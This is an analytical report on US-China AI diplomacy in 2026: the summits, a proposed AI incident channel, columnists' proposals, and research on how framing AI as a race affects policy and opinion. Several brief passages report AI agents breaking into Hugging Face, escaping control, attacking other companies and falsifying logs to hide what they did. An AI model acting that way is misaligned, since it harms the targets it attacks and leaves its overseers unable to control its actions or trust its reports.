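On 14 May 2026, while Trump was in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI. He said it would aim in particular to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminal gangs.

China's foreign ministry confirmed five days later that there would be talks, but it wasn't clear that the two governments had agreed on what to discuss. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, speaks of developing AI, improving its governance and contributing to "the progress of human civilization", but doesn't mention a protocol or non-state actors.

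Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told AFP that the talks might cover more than in 2024, including issues such as youth employment. He also thought discussing chip exports at separate meetings might improve the atmosphere.

### Washington, September 2026

The talks began shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the two sides held their first AI dialogue during their eighth round of trade consultations. If they discuss AI safety only when trade talks are scheduled, a trade dispute could easily interrupt those discussions. The shared schedule doesn't mean that anyone offered a safety promise in return for a tariff cut.

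At the summit, which ran from 23 to 25 September, the two governments published separate accounts. The American wording below comes from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese wording comes mostly from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

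| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |

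The last Chinese phrase, from a ministry statement in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, is a polite way of not agreeing. Trump dislikes the word "artificial", which he thinks makes the technology sound fake, and uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, so the two governments probably mean the same thing. A channel limited to superintelligence in the usual sense would have missed every incident so far.

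Neither text says when the channel would open, what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. AI is seventh on the Chinese list, just before the arrival of two pandas at Atlanta's zoo.

Officials gave a few details of the agenda afterwards. Bessent said future discussions could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The possible topics he named thus included loss of control as well as misuse. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said the two presidents had agreed to prevent "the misuse and abuse of AI", according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Xi had said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control.

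Trump ruled out a slowdown. Before the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards, he said that America was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. His stated reason was that America was at least a year ahead, though most tests had found a smaller lead.

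### What would the incident channel need?

Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing breaks into a hospital's computers in Chengdu. For the channel to help, several things would have to happen, most of them based on what specialists told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*:

1. The company notices and tells the US government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents.
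2. Officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. The two governments would have to agree on a threshold. Kyle Chan expects it to involve serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
3. Technical staff in the two countries exchange enough detail to stop the agent. They also have to protect secrets about the model and the hospital's defences, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival would depend on how well they do so.
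4. In the worst cases, the warning goes to the top. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says this should happen quickly if an incident affects the systems that control nuclear weapons.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. A company relying on such logs might unknowingly pass on a false account, which Beijing might later take for a lie. The channel would therefore need a way to correct early reports without starting an argument about who deceived whom.

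Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. The channel is much more useful for accidents, because a government that had ordered an attack would be unlikely to report it. A government could also use the channel to deny responsibility for someone else's attack, but the other side would have to decide whether to believe the denial.

The two countries were still setting up the channel in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes Bessent as saying in a speech that they "are establishing" it.

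### Shenzhen, and the exchange due in November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Pacific economies. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen "communication and coordination" against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The United States hadn't published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared.

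Bessent's version was more specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that he told CNBC the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". If Xi did agree to that, it goes well beyond the Lima statement, because it covers conventional war too. It might restrict the autonomous drones that some American strategists want for defending Taiwan, depending on what "major" means. But the Chinese account mentions only human control in general, so it is hard to hold China to the more specific promise Bessent described on television.

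The next day, at the White House, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", because superintelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. Trump did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them.

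His tone had also changed quickly. WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen the day before, he had vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. The two statements are compatible if he objects to international bodies but not to a bargain with Xi. However, Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that he repeated at the same press conference that "Whoever wins SI wins". Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted there, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage the risks together while America keeps its lead.

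It isn't clear whether the exchange promised for November took place. In his speech, which Sputnik reported on 11 November, Bessent said "we have begun that important work", but he meant setting up the dialogue. He still expected the two sides to compare their methods of testing advanced models before release. Neither government seems to have announced a session between then and 21 November, though officials could have met quietly or later in the month.

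The Korea Times had suggested in September that the White House's phrase about the next exchange referred to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. If a conversation between presidents counts as an exchange, the two governments kept their promise. But Trump and Xi can't have said much about how to test a model, because they met for about an hour and also discussed Taiwan, trade and drugs.

### What did the columnists get?

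| Request | What had happened by 21 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Beall: a sentence in a joint statement and an official on each side to follow it up | Similar sentences in separate statements; Bessent spoke for the American side |
| Kempe: AI danger at the top of the September agenda | Both leaders discussed AI, but it came seventh of eight on the Chinese list |
| Friedman: joint defence of water systems, power grids and the internet | Nothing announced |
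| Friedman and Mundie: common safeguards inside AI systems | "Joint guardrails" with no published content, and a plan to compare testing methods |
| Mallaby: a possible trade of chip controls for limits on open models | No trade; Washington tightened the controls |

The modest proposals, such as Beall's, did best. The governments could agree to this much without giving anything up, which is also a reason not to overstate the agreement's importance.

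Neither government answered Friedman's request for joint defence. The closest thing in the official record may be police cooperation between the two countries. In Shenzhen, Xi said that work against telecommunications and online fraud had "yielded positive results" and could go further. Investigators who already share evidence about one kind of online crime would be better prepared to cooperate on another, though protecting a power grid differs greatly from catching fraudsters.

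Friedman had also used the word "guardrails," but he meant rules built into every AI system, while Trump's "joint guardrails" could be anything from a shared list of forbidden uses to another hotline. Comparing testing methods would be useful, but each government could do that and then carry on as before.

The two governments moved further apart on chips. The Commerce Department announced its rule on overseas data centres three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the rule took effect on the day of the meeting. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Chips didn't come up in Trump's opening remarks to Xi or in the Chinese account of the meeting.

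Bessent ran the American side of the safety dialogue, and his department helped draft the new curbs, according to The Straits Times. Chinese officials were therefore supposed to trust warnings about runaway agents from a man who was also trying to cut off their computing power. This fits Beall's plan, which combines pressure on chips with cooperation on AI's dangers, better than it fits Mallaby's.

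### Did the summits produce much at all?

Most observers thought the summits produced little. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found "few major new deals" in the Beijing summit. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* described Xi's visit to Washington as marked "more by pomp than substance". KJZZ's report, from NPR, describes the November trip as mostly a set of agreements to keep talking.

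After two and a half years, the two governments had one statement about nuclear launches, a dialogue that had apparently met once, and a warning channel that didn't yet seem to work. None of these required companies in either country to do anything differently.

The defence of the September results is that the two governments could not have agreed to much more. Chris McGuire, who opposes trading away the chip controls, thought the results might already be near the limit of what relations between the two countries allowed. He said that talks could still help each government understand the risks. Analysts cited by CBS News similarly valued the working groups because they might keep disputes from escalating. A working warning channel would be useful even if the summits were otherwise only for show.

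Trump and Xi planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. That would give them an early chance to say what the guardrails were.

### Did any column influence them?

Timing alone doesn't show that a column published before a summit influenced its result. Better evidence would be an official citing the column, a meeting it prompted, or reporting on who persuaded whom. No such evidence seems to have come to light for any of the agreements on AI.

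The dates also make some of the obvious candidates unlikely. By July 2026, Reuters had reported that the two governments planned AI talks for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). That was well before Amodei's essay and the September columns by Kempe and Friedman. Beall's article came out the day Bessent announced his protocol, too late to have suggested it.

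A simpler explanation is that the officials and the columnists were following the same news, from which they could easily have reached similar conclusions separately. AFP's report on the Beijing summit mentions the alarm over Claude Mythos. By the time Trump announced the guardrails, he had replaced the White House's cyber director because of technology outages at home.

Where there is any sign of contact, the information flowed from government to columnist. Friedman's unnamed sources told him about Bessent's talks with the Chinese, so he was learning about a policy already under way. The People's Daily editor who answered Friedman in November had obviously read him, but that doesn't show whether Xi had.

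Private influence is harder to rule out. Mundie and Beall have both met Chinese experts, and either may have changed somebody's mind in an unreported conversation.

The same test applies to the columnists who wanted America to race. For most of 2026, Trump's policy was closer to Marc Thiessen's advice than to Friedman's, but Trump had been saying similar things since at least July, two months before Thiessen's column.

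## Which risks and remedies did the US–China lens favour, and which did it leave out?

Writers who viewed AI through US–China relations mostly wanted presidents and diplomats to deal with it. They wrote much less about what companies should have to do before releasing a model or what other countries could contribute. Loss of control was a leading concern for several of them by September 2026. Most Americans say they want safety rules even if they slow AI down, but there is very little evidence on whether talk of a race changes their minds.

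### Ten articles compared

Every article in the table is a signed opinion piece from 2025 or 2026 that names a danger from AI and discusses it in terms of the United States and China. No writer appears more than twice. The selection favours variety of opinion, so it doesn't represent all commentary. Several articles describe more than one danger, so choosing the main one took some judgment.

| Article | Main danger | Who must act | Remedy |
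|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman, September 2025 | Economic loss, then misuse and loss of control | Both governments | A referee inside every AI system |
| Beall, May 2026 | AI weapons and loss of control | Both governments | A joint statement, an official on each side, tighter US chip controls |
| Xiao, May 2026 | Misuse by small groups, and war by mistake | Both governments | Incident reports and talks on testing |
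| Niall Ferguson, June 2026 | War between states | Both governments | A non-proliferation regime for powerful models |
| Friedman, September 2026 | Loss of control | Both governments and their companies | A slowdown, joint defence of infrastructure, company liability |
| Kempe, September 2026 | Loss of control | Trump and Xi | Common safeguards |
| Thiessen, September 2026 | A rival's dominance | The United States | No slowdown |
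| Hastings, 2026 | War between states | Nuclear powers | Keeping AI away from nuclear weapons |
| *How America can remain the world's AI superpower*, 2026 | A rival's dominance | The US government and AI companies | Energy and skilled workers, reviews of new models, tax breaks for strict safety standards |
| Capri, 2026 | An arms race that neglects safety | Middle powers | Shared safety institutions |

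Half of these articles favour dangers with a human culprit, as might be expected of foreign-affairs writers, since diplomats know how to deal with governments and police know how to deal with gangs. But Beall, Kempe and Friedman, in his later column, all put AI that escapes control at or near the top of their list of dangers. All three wrote after Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, so events probably shaped their choice as much as their profession did.

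The failures they describe are spectacular, though. None of the ten articles is mainly about software that gives a patient the wrong dose, unfairly turns down a loan or puts a translator out of work. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev sort the main stories about AI risk into those of people who fear a catastrophe from AGI, those of accelerationists, and those of critical scholars who stress present-day harms. The ten articles contain plenty of the first two but hardly any of the third. Foreign-affairs columnists may leave out problems like faulty dosing software because a hospital can fix them without an international summit.

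Diplomacy dominates the remedies more clearly. Six of the ten articles call for Washington and Beijing to act together. Ferguson, for example, mainly proposes a bargain between the superpowers, even though he sees the companies' part in the problem. His 2026 paper for the Hoover Institution describes two "barely controlled" races, one between about five companies and the other between the two superpowers.

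In this table, only Beall's remedy includes chip controls, but chips get more attention in the wider debate, where Mallaby, Amodei and the Fudan researchers all wrote about them at length.

Friedman's support for company liability in September 2026 is the clearest exception to the preference for diplomacy. Another is the *AI superpower* column's proposal for tax breaks that would reward companies for being careful. Xiao's talks on testing and Capri's institutions also deal with how people check a model, but through agreements between governments.

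This preference matters because some of the worst incidents so far were domestic. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Congress could have required stronger test environments, outside inspections before risky experiments, and prompt reports to the government, all without China's agreement.

Europe and India hardly appear as actors. In Friedman's 2025 plan, the United States and China settle a standard and other countries then receive it. But Capri gives middle powers the leading role, and Hastings's demand would also apply to Britain, France and India because they have nuclear weapons. In American politics, Europe mostly serves as a warning. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that America won't beat China if it decides to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

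*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School, challenges the idea of a race between two superpowers that only one can win. Columnists who wanted a view from outside the United States and China could have turned to its contributors, who include a former Japanese foreign minister, a member of the House of Lords and two French envoys for the Paris AI summit.

### Is talk of a race itself a danger?

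Researchers were worried about talk of an AI race well before most of these columns appeared. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the risks of a real race and of simply describing AI development as one. They thought such competition might encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They accepted that the description was partly true, since companies were competing for a small number of talented researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that might encourage cooperation.

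Ó hÉigeartaigh was more pointed in 2025, when he called the story of a race towards "decisive strategic advantage" a "dangerous fiction", in a line that Transformer quotes. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that whoever gains it dominates everyone else for good, which is what Thiessen fears.

Beijing's published plans are the best evidence for "fiction". Transformer reports that China's most comprehensive AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways to develop general AI. But the same article acknowledges that the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI. "Fiction" therefore describes the government's plans better than the companies' ambitions, and only as far as Beijing has stated those plans in public.

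A false story could still cause a real race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the idea takes hold. This might happen as follows:

1. American officials announce that they are racing China for dominance.
2. Chinese experts who favour caution lose arguments at home, because caution now looks like surrender.
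3. Beijing puts more money into advanced AI.
4. American officials cite the spending as proof that they were right.

A little evidence supports the second step. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant complained that the plan's first line, which says the United States is in a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China arguing for guardrails. One remark at a conference can't establish that American rhetoric changed Chinese policy, but it describes the kind of harm Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had in mind.

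*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that the arms-race story keeps American politicians from regulating ambitiously and reduces international efforts to "toothless statements of principle". Transformer gives examples of companies using this story to oppose regulation. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests before the release of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

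These examples are good evidence that companies found the argument useful. They don't show that the argument changed any votes, because companies with money and lobbyists have other ways to oppose a bill.

The history Transformer tells also makes it hard to blame the race story for any one policy. The Biden administration used it to justify restricting chip sales. The Trump administration used it to justify removing rules at home, and some of its officials used it to justify selling chips to China, on the grounds that America wins if the world runs on American technology. So the story can support a new rule as well as the removal of one. (Transformer discloses that its main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, also funded research groups that appear to have influenced Biden's approach. The article is therefore partly a criticism of its own funder's friends.)

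### Do newspapers in general write this way?

American news reporting on AI seems cautious rather than fixated on winning. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) covers 12,924 articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were about AI, and the rest were for comparison. Piper and Pearman used two language models to generate a moral for each article, meaning the lesson a reader might take from it, along with a few keywords.

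North American stories about AI stressed risk, scepticism, exploitation and greed more than stories elsewhere did, and stressed cooperation, collaboration and competitiveness less. Critics of framing AI as a race would expect less emphasis on cooperation, but not less on competitiveness. The lower emphasis on competitiveness suggests that columnists who want America to win are not simply repeating the tone of the news pages.

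Much of the caution in North American articles about AI reflected the general negativity of the region's journalism. Piper and Pearman estimated that a North American article about AI had a 33.1 percent chance of being negative, compared with 12.8 to 14.7 percent in the other regions. But the figure for North American articles on other subjects was even higher, at 40.8 percent. When the researchers adjusted for this negativity, North America's lead in cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0.

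The study's articles end four months before DeepSeek released R1, so they miss the period when most of these columns appeared. All the outlets publish in English, so the Chinese articles aren't the ones most Chinese people read. The two models agreed only weakly to moderately on which keywords mattered most, though human readers found the great majority of the keywords at least moderately relevant.

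Another content analysis, *Disappointment or hype?*, found that three leading American dailies covered AI in a cautious tone and paid more attention to everyday uses and current effects than to speculative futures. The tone was more positive when only the developers or sellers of an AI tool were discussing it. Friedman and Thiessen take almost the opposite focus, writing about what AI might soon do to the world. Their columns may give readers something the news pages don't, but readers also have less everyday reporting to check them against.

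*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, cites a comparison in which left-leaning newspapers stressed fairness and inequality while centre-right ones leaned towards competitiveness and national leadership. The comparison covered only The New York Times and The Guardian, so it provides very little evidence about the centre-right press, though the pattern is plausible. The review also cites an analysis of Chinese state-aligned media that found almost no stories about risk. That finding no longer fits the English-language state press, which by 2026 was discussing how to keep AI under human control.

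None of these studies counts how often opinion columns present AI as a race with China. The research that comes closest is either too old or about something broader:

- CSET's *Mainframes* examined more than 4,000 articles for competitive language, but they date from 2012 to 2019.
- Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *A 'New Arms Race'?*, compared how The Washington Post and the South China Morning Post portrayed the two countries' competition. They published eight months before ChatGPT appeared.
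- Xie and Jiang (2025), in *Digital technology races between China and the US*, studied American coverage of Chinese digital technology in general.

The claim that the race story dominates opinion pages rests on impressions, including those from ten chosen articles, because nobody has done a proper count.

### What does the framing do to readers?

The best way to test whether mentioning China changes people's views would be to ask two randomly chosen groups whether AI companies should slow down, and to mention China to only one of them. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on the 2025 and 2026 columns.

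The closest evidence is an experiment in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a survey of 2,000 American adults that the research centre GovAI published in January 2019. All respondents read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles. One quoted a security official who wanted America to invest heavily and stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war. The third also warned of war, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

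Everyone then responded to two statements. The first was that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that America should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if it had to give up some advantages.

Only the article with Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with the statement about military investment by 27 percent. The call to stay ahead of China changed little. This is slight evidence that the race-to-win argument doesn't persuade people, but they had already read about an arms race, so the call may have had little to add. Surprisingly, Hawking's warning about the same war had much less effect than Musk's. The result seems to depend on who gives the warning, so it may not apply to Friedman or Thiessen.

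Many participants in the experiment didn't see investment and cooperation as opposites, and 29 percent of those who agreed with cooperating also wanted more spending on military AI. Beall's mixture of pressure and talks would make sense to them.

A survey by America's New Majority Project, which divides the electorate into a "New Majority" and a "Left Minority", came closer to testing the argument in Thiessen's column. At first, 66 percent of respondents wanted policies that limit rapid AI development and 19 percent wanted policies that allow it. After interviewers raised the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, support for limits fell to 50 percent and support for allowing rapid development rose to 33 percent.

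The survey wording in America's New Majority Project (2024) explains part of the shift. Respondents read that slowing AI in the United States could let China and the Chinese Communist Party take the lead, and then had to say which was the "greater risk to the safety of the American people". They read no opposing argument, such as that fast development could cause an accident. The survey also had no comparison group, so some people may have changed their answers because they recognised its purpose. Even so, this is the best sign that the race argument changes people's views, though half of respondents still wanted limits after reading it.

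A different problem for Friedman is that, in the same survey, 74 percent of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. A president who wanted such an agreement would do better to talk about inspections than about trust.

When pollsters make people choose between safety and speed, most people usually choose safety. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report a Gallup survey in which 80 percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while only 9 percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Gallup's partner was an unlikely sponsor for this result, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank chaired by Eric Schmidt. But the question didn't mention China, and it asked about *maintaining* rules, which people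 may find easier to accept than adding new ones.

In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reports a survey of 2,702 registered voters that his firm, Change Research, ran in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead over China as a result. Republicans were less keen, but more of them supported regulation than opposed it. In a survey of 2,299 voters a year earlier, a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

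In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) tested eight ways of asking 1,007 likely voters about AI oversight. Support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. It was lowest for federal national-security testing, so presenting a rule as a matter of security didn't obviously make it more popular. On another question, 84 percent agreed that the risk of losing control of AI was serious and that Congress should make sure someone addressed it. That figure is probably too high, because the question combined two claims and people tend to agree with statements that sound responsible. It still suggests that the public takes loss of control seriously, regardless of which risks columnists emphasised.

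When pollsters ask only about leadership, Americans sound more like Thiessen. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of 2,000 people rated American leadership at least six out of ten for importance. RAND took this as a "resounding yes" to the idea that America must win. But the question mentioned no trade-offs, and most people will say that winning is important if they don't have to give anything up for it. In the same survey, people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about China leading. That worry seems to come from what people think of China, so a columnist who mentions China may be drawing on feelings that have little to do with AI.

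Many readers also wrongly believe that China leads the AI race. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults, 36 percent thought China was ahead in developing AI, only 12 percent thought the United States was, and another third weren't sure. Most tests at the time put the best Chinese models several months behind the best American ones. Many people who read a warning about falling behind therefore think America already has, and they may see less reason for patience than readers who know about the American lead.

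The public seems to find it easier than politicians do to favour both an American lead over China and safety rules. In January 2025 the AI Policy Institute (2025) asked people which approach they preferred for keeping that lead. Export controls and security requirements got 45 percent, subsidies and less regulation got 25 percent, and the remaining 30 percent weren't sure.

People in China may also favour regulating AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that support for regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States. Beijing already regulates AI, and Chinese respondents may be wary of contradicting their government in a survey. But the finding doesn't fit the common picture of two nations willing to put up with anything to win.

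### The case for looking at two countries

The best defence of the US–China lens is that these two countries build nearly all the most advanced AI. They had about 90 percent of the world's AI computing clusters in May 2025, according to Adam Segal. The Australian university UTS (2025) places only these two in the top tier of AI powers, because no other country is strong in everything from infrastructure and research to commercial applications. An agreement between the EU, India and Japan could set excellent standards and still do nothing about a dangerous model trained in the United States or China.

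Some remedies, such as Mallaby's ban on releasing powerful models or a halt to the most advanced research, would fail if they left out either the United States or China. For these, Friedman is right to start with Washington and Beijing, and Thiessen is right to ask what China would do.

The lens also brought AI's dangers to people who might otherwise have missed them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes an older study of three leading American newspapers, which found that most of the 399 AI stories ran in the business and technology pages and dealt mainly with productivity and profit. When a foreign-affairs columnist writes that AI could shut down a power grid, diplomats and officials who skip those pages may read it.

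The United States and China build most of the world's AI, but other countries control some of what matters. Most of the best chips come from Taiwan, and Washington's new rule on overseas computing depends on what happens in data centres in Singapore and Malaysia. Countries that build no advanced models can still decide what their hospitals and banks may buy.

The defence is weakest for rules that work without China's participation, such as company liability, a duty to report break-ins, and outside tests before a model's release. These rules would make an American accident less likely, though they wouldn't stop a Chinese one. In 2026, the agents known to have escaped and attacked other companies were American.
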